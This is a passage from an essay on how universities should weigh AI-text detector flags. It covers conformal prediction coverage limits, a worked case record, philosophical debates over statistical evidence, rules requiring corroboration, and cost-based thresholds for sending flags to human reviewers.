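If the 90th smallest score is 0.8, the set contains every label to which the classifier gives a probability of at least 20%. An essay with 70% for "AI-written" and 30% for "human-written" gets both labels, and an essay with 95% and 5% gets only "AI-written". With a better classifier, the threshold might be 0.35, so a label would need at least 65%. An essay with 60% and 40% would then get an empty set, which means neither label fits it well by the standard of the held-out cases.

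If Y is the true label of a new case X and C(X) is its prediction set, the guarantee is

P(Y is in C(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

The probability on the left is called coverage. The guarantee holds for any classifier, though a poor one will list both labels more often. The guarantee requires the held-out cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that changing their order would not change the probability of the data. The score of the new essay's true label is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and in that case the set includes the true label.

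With few held-out cases, the position in step 3 can exceed n, in which case there is no threshold and the method lists every label. With 20 cases, this happens at any error level below 1 in 21, or 4.8%. A university with only 20 old lab reports by second-language writers could not use them to rule out "human-written" at the 1% level, however high the detector's score.

Exchangeability is a strong assumption in a dispute. A university's known human-written essays date from before ChatGPT, and students may write differently now. The vendor may also have updated the detector since the threshold was calculated. Disputed essays have been flagged by a detector and contested by a student, so they are not a random sample of all essays.

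### Coverage is an average

Suppose a method has 95% coverage for 900 people and 45% for another 100. It covers 855 people in the first group and 45 in the second, or 900 of 1,000. This meets its 90% coverage guarantee, but its sets leave out the correct label for 55 of the 100 people in the smaller group.

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, describes a 5% overall error rate that is 10% for men and 0% for women, and notes that both could object to calling it 5%. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but could be wrong for every patient under 25. Hullman and colleagues found applied papers that still describe such prediction sets as "personalized" or "individualized" measures of uncertainty.

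Average coverage can also hide a high error rate for one label. In the earlier pool where AI wrote 1% of the essays, the detector gave each essay one label and was right about 98.9% of the time, so its labels, treated as prediction sets, have 98.9% coverage. But when the label is "AI-written", it is right only 48% of the time. A student who sees "98.9% coverage" beside her flag will greatly overestimate the evidence against her.

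An average still limits how widespread poor coverage can be. Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, proves that if average coverage is at least 1 − α, then for any share δ,

at least 1 − δ of cases have coverage of at least 1 − α/δ.

With 90% average coverage and δ = 20%, at least 80% of cases have coverage of 50% or more. The result does not show which cases are in the remaining 20%.

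The promise also holds on average over all possible held-out samples, whereas a vendor usually draws one. A bound in Vovk gives at least a 95% chance that a sample of 1,000 held-out cases, with a target error rate of 10%, will yield a true error rate below 14%.

### Why no method can promise coverage to each person

Vovk, adapting a proof by Lei and Wasserman, shows that no method can give a useful guarantee of 90% coverage that holds in every individual case, whatever the data are like.

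Suppose some method does meet it. Take one essay, described in so much detail that the chance of another essay matching it exactly is zero. Imagine a second world identical to the real one, except that AI wrote every essay in a region around this one, a region so small that the held-out cases almost certainly include nothing from it. The method receives practically the same data in both worlds, so it must give practically the same answers. In the second world "AI-written" is the true label, so the method must list it at least 90% of the time there, and therefore in the real world too. The same argument applies to a third world in which people wrote every essay in the region, so the method must also list "human-written" at least 90% of the time in the real world.

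The method therefore lists both labels at least 80% of the time, even for an essay that is easy to classify. When the prediction is a number instead of a label, the interval becomes infinitely long.

Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee would help, such as 95% coverage for every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. A crude method can meet this guarantee by aiming for 99.5% coverage overall. It then misses at most 0.5% of people, so even if they all belong to one group of the minimum size, that group's error rate is at most 5%. This makes the predictions much wider, but Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better if the guarantee must hold for every such group, including arbitrary collections of dissimilar people.

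Reporting a range for the person's own probability does not avoid the limit. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, shows that a range guaranteed without assumptions to contain the true probability 90% of the time must also contain the outcome (0 or 1) 90% of the time. If the true probability is 50% for everyone, the range must be at least 90 percentage points wide on average, however much data is collected.

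These proofs depend on descriptions so detailed that no two cases match. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021) finds that narrow ranges are possible when the number of distinct descriptions is much smaller than the square of the number of known cases. An integrity office could meet this condition by describing essays only by genre, length and the writer's first language, but it would then be measuring groups again and would have to defend its choice of groups. It could also assume that similar essays have similar error rates, which makes better estimates for individuals possible. The record should then state that assumption, since the result depends on it.

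### Guarantees for groups and labels

Conformal prediction can guarantee coverage within groups chosen beforehand. It does this by dividing the held-out cases by group and calculating a separate threshold for each. In the example of 1,000 people, this would raise coverage for the smaller group from 45% to at least 90%. But sets in that group would more often contain both labels, and each group needs enough held-out cases of its own. *Conditionality principle under unconstrained randomness* (2024) traces current research on coverage for particular kinds of case back to this idea, and describes the results as "mathematically less satisfying" but promising in practice.

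The groups can also be the true labels. This matters when one label is rare, because a method can have good average coverage while ignoring that label. If AI wrote 10% of essays, listing only "human-written" every time gives 90% coverage but covers none of the AI-written essays. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) tested standard conformal prediction on 15 datasets with a rare label, including ones on card fraud and disease. In the worst cases, it covered less than 1% of the examples with the rare label. Setting a separate threshold for each label raised coverage of the rare label by 61.7 percentage points on average.

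Separate thresholds also allow a different error level for each label. Vovk notes that letting spam through usually does much less harm than treating a real email as spam. Likewise, a university could accept missing 10% of AI-written essays but wrongly rule out "human-written" for only 1% of human-written ones, which would cap the false positive rate at 1%.

Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Bounding False Positives*, applied this to AI detection by setting thresholds from human-written texts alone. A single strict threshold let most of the AI text through. They found that detectors' scores varied strongly with text length, so they set a separate threshold for each range of lengths, which caught more AI text under the same cap on false positives. Their threshold-setting and test texts came from the same datasets, so the two were exchangeable by design. A university that sets thresholds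 on old essays can't assume that new essays are exchangeable with them.

### A record for one essay

Suppose a student who writes in English as a second language hands in a history essay under a "no AI" rule. A detector flags it. She says she wrote it and used Grammarly only to correct grammar. All details and figures in this record are invented.

| Entry | What the reviewer writes |
|---|---|
| Score | The detector labels 84% of sentences as AI, and its threshold is 20%. Version and date attached. |
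| Group | History essays by second-language writers. The detector flagged 12 of 400 known human-written ones, or 3% (plausibly 1.6% to 5.2%). The rate for all students is 1%. |
| Other inputs | Sensitivity 85%. Base rate 10% (plausibly 5% to 20%). |
| Reliability of the flag | 76% (46% to 93%) |
| Labels not ruled out | At a 5% error level: AI-written. At a 1% level: AI-written or human-written. |
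| Other models | Of ten retrained models, seven flag the essay. Their scores run from 9% to 91%. |
| Evidence from elsewhere | The version history shows nine writing sessions over eleven days and no large pasted passages. Five days after handing in the essay, she explained its argument and sources well. |
| Probability that AI wrote it, on all the evidence | 8% to 77% |
| If the rule allows grammar correction | The evidence does not show a violation. |
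| If the rule bans all AI assistance | She broke it, by her own account. |
| What would change this | A test of the detector on grammar-corrected essays. A pasted passage in the version history. A ruling on what "no AI" means. |

The 76% comes from the odds form of Bayes' theorem. A base rate of 10% gives odds of 1 to 9, and a flag multiplies them by 0.85 / 0.03, or about 28. The low end of the range combines the lowest base rate with the highest false positive rate, and the high end does the reverse.

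To build the prediction set, the reviewer counts how many of the 400 human-written essays scored at least as high as the disputed essay, and finds nine. Including the disputed essay makes this 10 in 401, or 2.5%, so the set excludes "human-written" at a 5% error level but includes it at 1%. The 2.5% is not the chance that the essay is human-written. The set includes "AI-written" at both levels because many AI-written essays scored lower than the disputed one.

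The split among the models is recorded on its own line and left out of the calculation, because models that share most of their training data do not provide independent evidence. The line shows that three of the ten models, each used alone, would not have led to an accusation.

The student's version history and interview change the result most. The reviewer judges that such evidence is between 4 and 10 times as common among students who wrote their essays as among those who had AI write them. Dividing the odds that AI wrote her essay by those numbers lowers the probability range from 46–93% to 8–77%. Nobody has measured the 4 or the 10, so the file should present them as the reviewer's judgement, with reasons. The calculation also assumes that anything that made the detector err, such as a plain style, did not affect the drafts or the interview.

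Hullman and colleagues give the theoretical reason for recording such evidence separately. A detector's probability can at best be calibrated for the text the detector receives, so a reviewer who knows more can decide worse by deferring to it than by using the extra knowledge. But when people have only the same information as a statistical model, the model tends to predict better on average. If the line for other evidence is empty, a reviewer who overrides the detector's probability because of a feeling about the prose is probably making the decision worse.

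Both sides can see from the last entry what to look for. The 400 essays in the archive had not been through a modern grammar checker, so the 3% false positive rate may be wrong for a student who used one. Suppose the university corrects the grammar of all 400 with Grammarly and runs the detector again, and it flags 60. The false positive rate is then 15%, and the final range falls from 8%–77% to 3%–26%. A 900-word passage pasted in a single step would raise the range, because the version history would no longer be evidence in her favour and might count against her.

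### When to keep a range

The best estimates of the inputs give 76%, which is a better single figure than 70%, the midpoint of 46% and 93%. A reviewer who needs a single figure should calculate it from the best estimates and write the range beside it.

Sometimes one figure is enough. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* notes that the source of uncertainty may not matter to someone who has to decide now. If every value in a range would lead to the same finding, the reviewer loses little by acting on the best estimate. For example, a reviewer who puts the probability of a violation between 3% and 26% would clear the student under any rule that requires a violation to be more likely than not.

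A range of 8% to 77% is different, because the two ends lead to opposite findings under that rule. The midpoint of about 42% would clear her, but only because the reviewer gave equal weight to two sets of assumptions without defending either. The range also shows that a cheap test could settle the matter, which reporting only 42% would hide.

An estimate should not average across readings of the rule. For the student whose screen recording proved that she used only grammar correction, the average would be 50%, which matches neither reading. A reviewer could also mistake it for doubt about the facts and look for drafts and recordings, when the only thing missing is a ruling on what "no AI" means.

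### Whether fuller records confuse reviewers

A busy reviewer might reasonably prefer one number to a page of ranges and conditions, because people misread statistical guarantees and extra information takes time to absorb.

The best evidence on this point is a preregistered trial reported in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024). In the main experiment, 450 people recognised objects in briefly shown photographs, judged the emotion in Reddit comments or classified names in sentences. Some had no help, some saw a model's three most likely labels, and some saw a conformal prediction set, a list of labels that was shorter when the model was more confident. On all three tasks, people with conformal sets were more accurate than both other groups. On the emotion task they got 59.1% right, compared with 55.4% for those who saw three labels.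 They were not consistently faster or slower.

So information about uncertainty did not confuse these people, and it helped them most when the set contained a single label. But they were members of the public choosing among 10 or 20 labels, not officers deciding whether someone had cheated. None of them saw a single probability instead of a set, so the trial does not compare the two forms. A case record is also far longer than a set, and accuracy on the emotion task fell to 56.9% when the researchers gave another group longer sets. When the model recognised a kind of object poorly, people with its help tended to do worse than people without it.

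These results support keeping a full record that opens with a short summary. The summary should give the finding and the most important doubt about it, and the calculations can follow for anyone who has to check them. For the history essay, the first line would be, "If grammar correction is allowed, the evidence does not show a violation; if it is banned, the student has admitted one."

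## Deciding whether a score alone can justify a penalty

In the file on the history essay, the version history and the interview did much to clear the student. Suppose the reviewer had neither, and knew only that a detector had flagged the essay and that 96% of its flags on such essays are correct. That figure is far above "more likely than not", and also above the 90% to 95% that Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Köhl (2023), in *Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial decisions*, give as a numerical reading of "beyond reasonable doubt". Even so, lawyers and philosophers have argued for decades about whether such a figure can be enough on its own, often using the example of an imaginary killing in a prison yard.

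### The prison yard

*Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence* (Krauss, 2020) describes a guard and 25 identically dressed prisoners in a closed yard. A distant witness sees the guard fall and one prisoner hide in a shed. The other 24 kill the guard, and the hidden prisoner then rejoins them. Nobody can tell who hid, so the probability that any one prisoner is guilty is 24 in 25, or 96%. Most people would still refuse to convict a prisoner on that figure alone.

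The same people usually accept less reliable evidence of another kind. In *Explaining the Justificatory Asymmetry between Statistical & Individualized Evidence*, Bolinger describes an attack by a single prisoner. An eyewitness who is right 85% of the time in such conditions names Alex. That seems enough to find him guilty, even though the chance of a mistake is 15% instead of 4%. This conflict between the probabilities and most people's judgement is called the proof paradox.

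In experiments that Krauss reviews, people were reluctant to assign blame on statistics alone, and they acquitted more readily when they could easily imagine the defendant being innocent. It is easy to imagine that any one of the prisoners in the shed is innocent. The reluctance could be just a quirk of psychology, but many philosophers think it is justified, and they have looked for something that the statistics lack.

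### What the statistics might lack

David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher propose asking whether evidence is sensitive, meaning that it would probably have been different had the accused been innocent. This is unrelated to a detector's sensitivity. If Alex had not attacked the guard, the eyewitness would probably not have named him. But if Alex had been the prisoner in the shed, the figure of 24 in 25 would have been the same. So if a verdict needs sensitive evidence, the testimony can support it but the figure can't.

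But it is doubtful that a verdict needs to be sensitive. Ross, in *Recent work on the proof paradox*, points out that a false conviction is never sensitive, because the court convicted an innocent person. Yet a court that believes several convincing eyewitnesses seems to judge correctly on its evidence, even if all of them were mistaken. Enoch and his co-authors don't think courts should value sensitivity for its own sake. Their practical argument is about incentives, since a prisoner in the yard gains nothing by staying out of the attack if the court convicts everyone who was there.

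Martin Smith proposes instead that a verdict needs normic support. Evidence gives a conclusion normic support if it would take more explanation for the conclusion to be false than for it to be true. If the eyewitness was wrong about Alex, there must be some explanation, such as bad light or a lie. If Alex turns out to be the prisoner who hid, there is nothing to explain, because it had to be someone. On this view, the figure would not justify a verdict even if it were 999 in 1,000.

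DNA evidence is the hardest case for this view. Sometimes the only evidence against a suspect is a match found by searching a database. Unrelated people's profiles occasionally match by chance, and such a coincidence needs no special explanation, so Smith's standard would rule out convictions based on the match alone. American appeal courts have allowed such convictions. Schmidt and colleagues argue that some DNA matches give normic support. Ross reports the worry that the standard would also exclude fingerprints.

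A third group of philosophers hold that it is wrong to punish someone without knowing that they are guilty. Someone with a lottery ticket doesn't know that it has lost until the result is out, however long the odds. Likewise, a jury that knows only that 24 in 25 prisoners attacked doesn't know that a particular prisoner did. Krauss accepts for the sake of argument that statistics can't give knowledge, but sees no good reason why a verdict should require it. He argues that people who might be victims of crime or of wrongful conviction care mainly about how often courts get it wrong.

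Bolinger's own explanation is the most useful of these for a reviewer. Reaching a verdict means settling a question, so that one stops looking for evidence and acts as if the answer were certain. That is reasonable only if new evidence is unlikely to change one's confidence much and the remaining doubt makes no difference to what one should do. A verdict based on a 96% score fails the first condition if nobody has opened the essay's version history, because ten minutes with the file could completely change the reviewer's confidence. The prison yard case is harder to explain this way because no more evidence is coming. Bolinger has to rely on the second condition there, arguing that verdicts based on group statistics expose every member of the group to new risks and so raise the stakes of a mistake.

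### The case for deciding on statistics

A rule against purely statistical verdicts also has victims, and Krauss includes among them the people whom the guilty have harmed or will harm. Krauss also shows that courts often decide cases without evidence about the individual. When a patient couldn't show whose pill caused an injury, courts have made the makers of a generic drug pay damages in proportion to their market share. Courts have also accepted statistics as proof of discrimination in hiring.

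In *Justice in Epistemic Gaps*, Ross defends such verdicts only in civil law. His main example is workers with mesothelioma, a disease caused by asbestos, who had breathed the dust at several employers. On a medical theory common at the time, a single fibre could cause the disease, so one employer was responsible but nobody could show which. Under the normal rules of proof, an entire class of sick workers would have got nothing from companies that had negligently exposed them. The courts eventually made exceptions to those rules.

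This argument gives little support to penalising a student on a flag alone. The workers had certainly suffered harm, each employer had exposed them to the dust, and better evidence was impossible to get. A flagged student may have done nothing wrong, and the university can usually ask for drafts. A failing grade is also a punishment, unlike damages, which compensate someone. Krauss's argument is a more serious challenge because it covers punishment too. He could ask why it should matter how the university arrived at its figure if 96% of flagged students are guilty.

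### Three ways to reach 91%

The same probability can put innocent people at very different risks. In an example with invented figures, a university penalises students in three classes if they probably had AI write their essays. In the first class, it has no detector and penalises everyone because an anonymous survey showed that 91% of the class used AI. The other two classes have detectors that catch 90% of AI-written essays.

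| | No detector | Weak detector | Strong detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of essays written by AI | 91% | 50% | 10% |
| Odds before the flag | 10 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 9 |
| The flag multiplies the odds by | No flag | 10 | 90 |
| Probability that a penalised student is guilty | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| Risk of a penalty for an innocent student | 100% | 9% | 1% |

In each class, one in eleven penalised students is innocent. But a student who writes her own essay is certain to be penalised in the first class, and has a 1% risk of it in the third. So even someone who cares only about error rates, as Krauss recommends, has a reason to treat the classes differently.

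The first class is again the prison yard. Chiao (2023), in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law*, treats "guilty if present in the yard" as a classifier and finds that it catches every attacker but clears nobody. He adds that the result depends on who was under suspicion. If the whole town might have taken part, the same rule would clear thousands of innocent people. But clearing people whom nobody suspected should not count in a test's favor.

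The table also shows when the argument about incentives matters. The penalty gives students in the first class no reason to avoid AI, because they will be penalized either way. Chiao replies that people also follow rules because they think the rules are right, so the loss of deterrence may be small. That is plausible for a rule against assaulting a guard, but less convincing for a disputed rule about Grammarly.

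The base rate describes what other students did, not what this student's essay shows, which is another reason to record it separately from the detector's error rates.

### Predictive and diagnostic evidence

*Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi, 2024) describes a similar difference in terms of causes. Predictive evidence is a factor that makes an act more likely, such as growing up in a violent household. Diagnostic evidence is an effect of the act, such as a fingerprint or an eyewitness's memory. People tend to be more uneasy about convicting on predictive evidence, because it would exist whether or not the accused committed the act.

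| Output | What the software uses | Kind of evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recidivism score | Facts such as age and criminal record | Predictive | What this person will do |
| Face match | An image from the scene and a photograph | Diagnostic | Whether someone else looks as similar, and what the person in the image did |
| AI-text score | The submitted text | Diagnostic | Whether the student writes like this without AI, and what the rule forbids |

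A recidivism score concerns an offence that hasn't happened, so it cannot be a trace of that offence. In the Wisconsin case *State v. Loomis*, a court sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after consulting his score from the risk tool COMPAS. Schmidt and colleagues consider such scores bare statistics and object to basing harsher sentences on them. Chiao points out that some legal questions are themselves about probabilities. To refuse bail, for instance, a judge needs to find a high risk that the accused will flee or offend, and a statistical score is relevant evidence of that risk. But the score is not evidence of whether the accused committed the crime that led to the arrest.

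A face match is more like a footprint. Di Bello and colleagues discuss a burglar who left shoe prints in US size 10. Wearing that size doesn't make anyone a likely burglar, and it counts against a suspect only because investigators found prints of that size at the scene. Likewise, a face counts against someone only because it resembles the face in an image of the event.

Diagnostic evidence can still be weak. Suppose a face recognition system wrongly matches an innocent person one time in a million, and the police search 10 million photographs. They should expect about ten false matches, so even if the search also finds the culprit, each match has only about a 9% chance of being the right person. The same match would be much stronger evidence against one of three people already suspected for other reasons.

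An AI-text score is diagnostic because how the student produced the essay shaped the text the detector examines. For many students it is also sensitive in the philosophers' sense, since the detector probably would not have flagged an essay they wrote themselves. It isn't sensitive for a student whose own prose the detector flags. The university can check for this by running the detector on several pieces she wrote under supervision. If it flags those too, the flag on the disputed essay is weak evidence. If it doesn't, the flag is stronger evidence, though a timed exam answer differs from an essay written at home.

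The case for penalising a student on a score alone is weaker under normic support. Turnitin's own test on old papers produced about 3,700 false positives. Such mistakes are routine enough that an innocent student's flag hardly needs a special explanation. In this respect it resembles a chance DNA match, though chance DNA matches are far rarer.

Di Bello and colleagues also show how diagnostic evidence can be unfair. They imagine witnesses who tell the truth but are willing to testify only against Black defendants. Race then affects who faces evidence by a route that doesn't pass through what the defendant did. Their principle, causal equal protection, requires that no such influence remains once all these routes are added up. Let r(a) be an innocent person's risk of a conviction or penalty if that person belonged to group a, where a is 0 or 1:

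r(a) = P(penalty | do(group = a), do(innocent)).

The principle requires that r(0) = r(1).

The "do" means that we imagine setting a fact to a chosen value and follow the effects, instead of comparing people who happen to differ. The principle is that an innocent person's risk of a penalty would have been the same if that person had belonged to the other group. They propose it for criminal trials and leave open how far it applies elsewhere, but it fits the detectors in the 2023 study of TOEFL essays well, because first language affected their scores through vocabulary. They suggest giving the same evidence less weight when the accused belongs to the affected group. For a flagged second-language writer, that means using her group's false positive rate.

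*Just probabilities* (Lee-Stronach, 2023) defends numerical standards of proof, such as "more likely than not", as long as the probability comes from an analysis of what caused the evidence and not from statistics alone. That condition would rule out the penalties in the class with no detector, but could allow one based on a flag that the reviewer has checked against the student's own writing.

### The right to be an exception

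A student might claim a right to a decision about her own case, however accurate the detector is on average. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (Cen and Raghavan, 2022) argues that the decision-maker has a corresponding duty not to assume that a rule learned from data suits the person it is about to harm. The decision-maker must first take enough care to rule out that the person is an exception, and how much care is enough varies from case to case.

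- *Individualisation* is how much relevant information about the person the rule takes into account. A detector that sees only the finished essay takes in very little.
- *Uncertainty* is the doubt that remains. More detail doesn't always reduce it, as the reference class problem shows.
- *Harm* determines how much of the other two is enough. A trivial consequence may need only a quick look.

A decision can violate the right even if it is correct, as when a judge tosses a coin to choose a sentence and happens to get it right. A careful decision-maker can also respect the right and still make a mistake, so disliking a decision isn't enough to overturn it. The right mainly shifts the burden of proof to the decision-maker. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court reasoned that Loomis could have denied or explained the information behind his score. Cen and Raghavan object that this asked far too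 much of him, because he could not see how the software worked. Under their proposal, the court would have had to show that the score suited his case.

They don't set out how to measure harm or how much certainty each level of harm requires. Without those standards, an institution can claim it took due care after almost any amount of checking.

Chiao doubts the intuition behind such a right, that showing something is true of many people just like you differs from showing it is true of you. His best argument is that individual judgement relies on generalisations too. A judge who refuses a man bail after noting that he is unemployed and has a drug problem is using beliefs about unemployed people and drug users that the judge has probably never tested. Courts also have to treat like cases alike, which requires deciding which features of a case matter and ignoring the rest.

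A demand for individual proof can also hurt the weaker side. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a man sentenced to death in Georgia presented statistics suggesting that killers of white victims were far more likely to be sentenced to death than killers of Black victims. The US Supreme Court rejected his claim 5–4 because the figures didn't show that any official had discriminated against him personally. A university that penalises students based on a detector's statistics would find it hard to justify dismissing statistics that second-language students bring against the detector.

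Chiao's argument undermines the idea that human judgement is free of statistics, but most of Cen and Raghavan's duty still stands. Their right requires someone to check for relevant facts that the rule left out, but it allows decisions to rely on generalisations. A rule can be consistent and open to such facts if everyone in the same position gets the same check.

### Whether people find the exceptions

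That check is worth making only if people are good at it, and a long line of research suggests that they often aren't. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) traces this research to a 1928 study of parole in Illinois. The sociologist Ernest Burgess gave prisoners one point for each of 21 favourable factors, such as having held a job. Of the 68 men with at least 16 points, only one offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Burgess's scores predicted reoffending about as well as two prison psychiatrists did, or better, and they covered every prisoner, while the psychiatrists made no prediction for some.

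In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed the studies then available and concluded that statistical rules were seldom worse than expert judgement and often better. Later reviews have found the same. In 2000, Grove and colleagues compared rules with experts on 136 predictions. The rules did clearly better on 46% of them, the two were about equal on 48%, and the experts did clearly better on less than 6%.

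Meehl gave the best-known example of the objection that a statistical table can miss a decisive fact about a single case. A table shows that a Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. A person would notice the leg and change the prediction, which the table doesn't allow for. Meehl replied that we should count how often experts are right when they claim to have found such an exception, and ignore them if they do worse than the table even in those cases.

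Recht answers that counting in this way settles the contest in advance. Suppose 100 flagged essays look the same to the reviewer and the software, and AI wrote 91 of them. If every correct answer earns a point, the best policy is to call all 100 AI-written, for 91 points. A reviewer who clears ten of them at random can expect about 83. More generally, let q be the share of cases with the same data that belong to the category, and let S(p, y) be the points for predicting p when the truth is y. The average score for these cases is

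q S(p, 1) + (1 − q) S(p, 0),

so the best prediction depends only on q and on how the points work. Nothing else about the person can matter. Recht calls this metrical determinism, because the choice of measure determines the best decision. For the nine students who wrote their own essays, a policy that scores 91 is wrong every time.

This explains much of Meehl's result, but the studies are still informative. The formula gives the best rule for someone who knows q. A real rule has to estimate q from past cases, and could do worse than an experienced psychiatrist if the estimate were poor or the population had changed. The studies show that this seldom happened. An institution that decides thousands of cases also has good reason to care about its average, since every wrongful penalty counts towards it. It can choose a measure that counts wrongful penalties more heavily than missed violations.

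Meehl compared predictions made by people and by rules from the same data, such as whether a prisoner would offend again. His evidence therefore gives no reason to skip checking a version history, which records something that has already happened and contains data the detector didn't have.

### A rule of corroboration

The two sides of the proof paradox agree more about real cases than about the prison yard example. Because Krauss holds that decision-makers should consider all the relevant evidence, Krauss has as much reason as Bolinger to object to a penalty imposed before anyone has looked at the drafts. A university can therefore adopt a policy that a score can start an inquiry but a penalty needs further evidence that this person broke the rule, without first settling the philosophical dispute.

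Turnitin, which produces the best-known score, gives the same advice. Its guide *Using the AI Writing Report* warns that the model can misidentify human writing and "should not be used as the sole basis for adverse actions against a student". Another guide, *What should I do if the AI Writing score is high?*, leaves the decision about misconduct to the instructor. These statements also suit the company, because they place responsibility for a wrongful penalty on the university. But they mean that a university cannot easily cite Turnitin's expertise to defend a penalty based on the score alone.

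Some universities have made the advice a requirement. According to the ABA Journal's *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet*, the University at Buffalo says instructors must have evidence beyond the software's result to show that a violation is more likely than not. UW-Whitewater (2026) tells its staff that detection is "one data point, not confirmation" and that a case needs several forms of evidence.

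Rules that require evidence beyond the score are easy to satisfy on paper, because almost anything can be counted as further evidence. Good corroboration is something the alleged misconduct would leave behind, comes from a check that could have favoured the student, and isn't prone to the same errors as the detector.

| Further evidence | Does it corroborate a flag? |
|---|---|
| The version history shows a 900-word passage pasted in one step | Yes, unless she drafted it in another program |
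| Soon after handing in the essay, she can't explain its argument | Yes, since she could have explained it |
| A second detector also flags the essay | Only weakly, because detectors can make the same mistakes |
| The lecturer finds the style suspicious after seeing the score | Hardly, because the score may have prompted the suspicion |
| She has no drafts | Only if the course told students to keep them |
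| Someone accused her of using AI last year | No, this is predictive evidence |
| Many of her classmates used AI | No, the base rate already includes this |

In Newby's case, a corroboration rule would have required someone to look for evidence of how he wrote the essay, starting with the tutor who had helped him.

The same rule can apply to a banned account. If Meta's software flags an account for fraud, the corroborating evidence might be the messages or payments involved. Even a senior reviewer can't corroborate the flag if they see only the score and the name of the rule the account allegedly broke.

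The drawback is that some people who broke the rule will escape a penalty because they left no other trace. A student can retype a chatbot's essay over several evenings and learn it well enough to pass an interview. Krauss would count this as a real loss, and it partly harms students who did the work themselves. A university can reduce it by telling students before they start an assignment to write in a program that saves their drafts, and by briefly interviewing every student within a week of the deadline.

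## Calculating when a case should go to a human reviewer

Interviewing a student or reading through an essay's version history takes staff time. A university with hundreds of flags can't do this for all of them, and neither can a platform with millions. Whether a person should review a flag depends on how likely the flag is to be wrong, how much harm a mistake would do, and how much time the review would take.

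The calculation goes back to C. K. Chow, who studied machines that read printed characters. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) weighted each of the machine's decisions by its consequences and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss. The machine could reject a character instead of guessing when the print was worn. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) described the best rule for when to reject, now called Chow's rule. The machine should reject a character when the expected loss from its best guess is higher than the loss from rejecting. According to *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023), the 1970 version treated all errors as equally bad, and later researchers extended it to errors that differ in severity. Disputes need the extended version because expelling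 an innocent student is far worse than missing a chatbot essay.

### The rule with a perfect reviewer

Let p be the probability that a flag is right, on all the evidence in the file. Let W be the cost of a wrongful penalty, M the cost of a missed violation, and r the cost of a review. If the reviewer always finds the truth, the three possible actions have these expected costs:

- upholding the flag costs (1 − p)W
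- dismissing it costs pM
- reviewing it costs r.

Upholding a flag automatically is cheaper than reviewing it only if (1 − p)W is less than r, or

p > 1 − r / W.

Dismissing the case automatically has a lower expected loss than reviewing it only if p < r / M. If p is between these two thresholds, a person should review the case.

The harm of a wrongful penalty and the effort of a review need a common unit. The simplest is one review, so r = 1. Suppose W = 20 for a wrongful warning, meaning the university would carry out 20 reviews to prevent one. The threshold for upholding a warning automatically is then 1 − 1/20, or 0.95. One in 20 flags at that threshold is wrong, so a perfect reviewer would examine 20 on average to find a mistake. If W = 1,000 for a wrongful expulsion, the threshold is 0.999.

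A flag from the detector in the earlier essay tables multiplies the odds of AI authorship by 90. It would rarely raise the probability to 0.999, because AI would have to have written about 92% of the essays in the pool. In the pool where AI wrote 10%, the detector's flags are right 91% of the time, so even a warning would need a review.

### Reviewers who make mistakes

Real reviewers uphold some wrong flags and dismiss some right ones. Write a for the probability that a reviewer upholds a wrong flag, and b for the probability that a reviewer dismisses a right one. A review then costs

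r + a(1 − p)W + bpM.

*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form of Chow's rule for this situation, under which a case goes to the expert if the classifier's expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least the penalty for asking.

Suppose p = 0.95, M = 50, a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, all invented figures. The table shows the expected loss from each action, measured in reviews.

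| Action | Warning (W = 20) | Expulsion (W = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Uphold | 1 | 50 |
| Dismiss | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| Review | 5.95 | 15.75 |

Review has by far the lowest expected loss when the penalty is expulsion. For a warning, its expected loss is almost six times that of upholding the flag, mainly because the reviewer lets off one violator in ten.

This reviewer is right in 89.5% of such cases, while someone who upheld every flag without looking would be right in 95%. But most of the reviewer's mistakes are missed violations, weighted at 50 each, and the reviewer prevents four in five wrongful expulsions, weighted at 1,000 each. A university that judged reviewers by accuracy alone would wrongly conclude that they make decisions worse.

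Human review is useful only if the reviewer sometimes changes the software's decision. For a reviewer who almost always agrees with the software, with a = 0.98 and b = 0, the expected loss from review is 1 + 0.98 × 50 = 50. This is the same as the loss from upholding the flag automatically, even though a wrongful expulsion is treated as a thousand times as bad as a review. Dismissing the flag would have a slightly lower expected loss than either.

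Reviewer error moves both thresholds. Upholding a flag automatically is cheaper than review if p is above

((1 − a)W − r) / ((1 − a)W + bM),

and dismissing it is cheaper than review if p is below

(r + aW) / ((1 − b)M + aW).

| Reviewer | Consequence | Dismiss if p is below | Uphold if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Warning | 2% | 95% |
| Perfect | Expulsion | 2% | 99.9% |
| a = 0.2, b = 0.1 | Warning | 10% | 71% |
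| a = 0.2, b = 0.1 | Expulsion | 82% | 99.3% |

The 82% threshold means that if the penalty is expulsion, the university should drop a case without a review even if the flag is 75% likely to be right. One in four students flagged at that level is innocent, and a reviewer who upholds one wrong flag in five puts them at too much risk. The university could still review the case if it were considering a lighter penalty.

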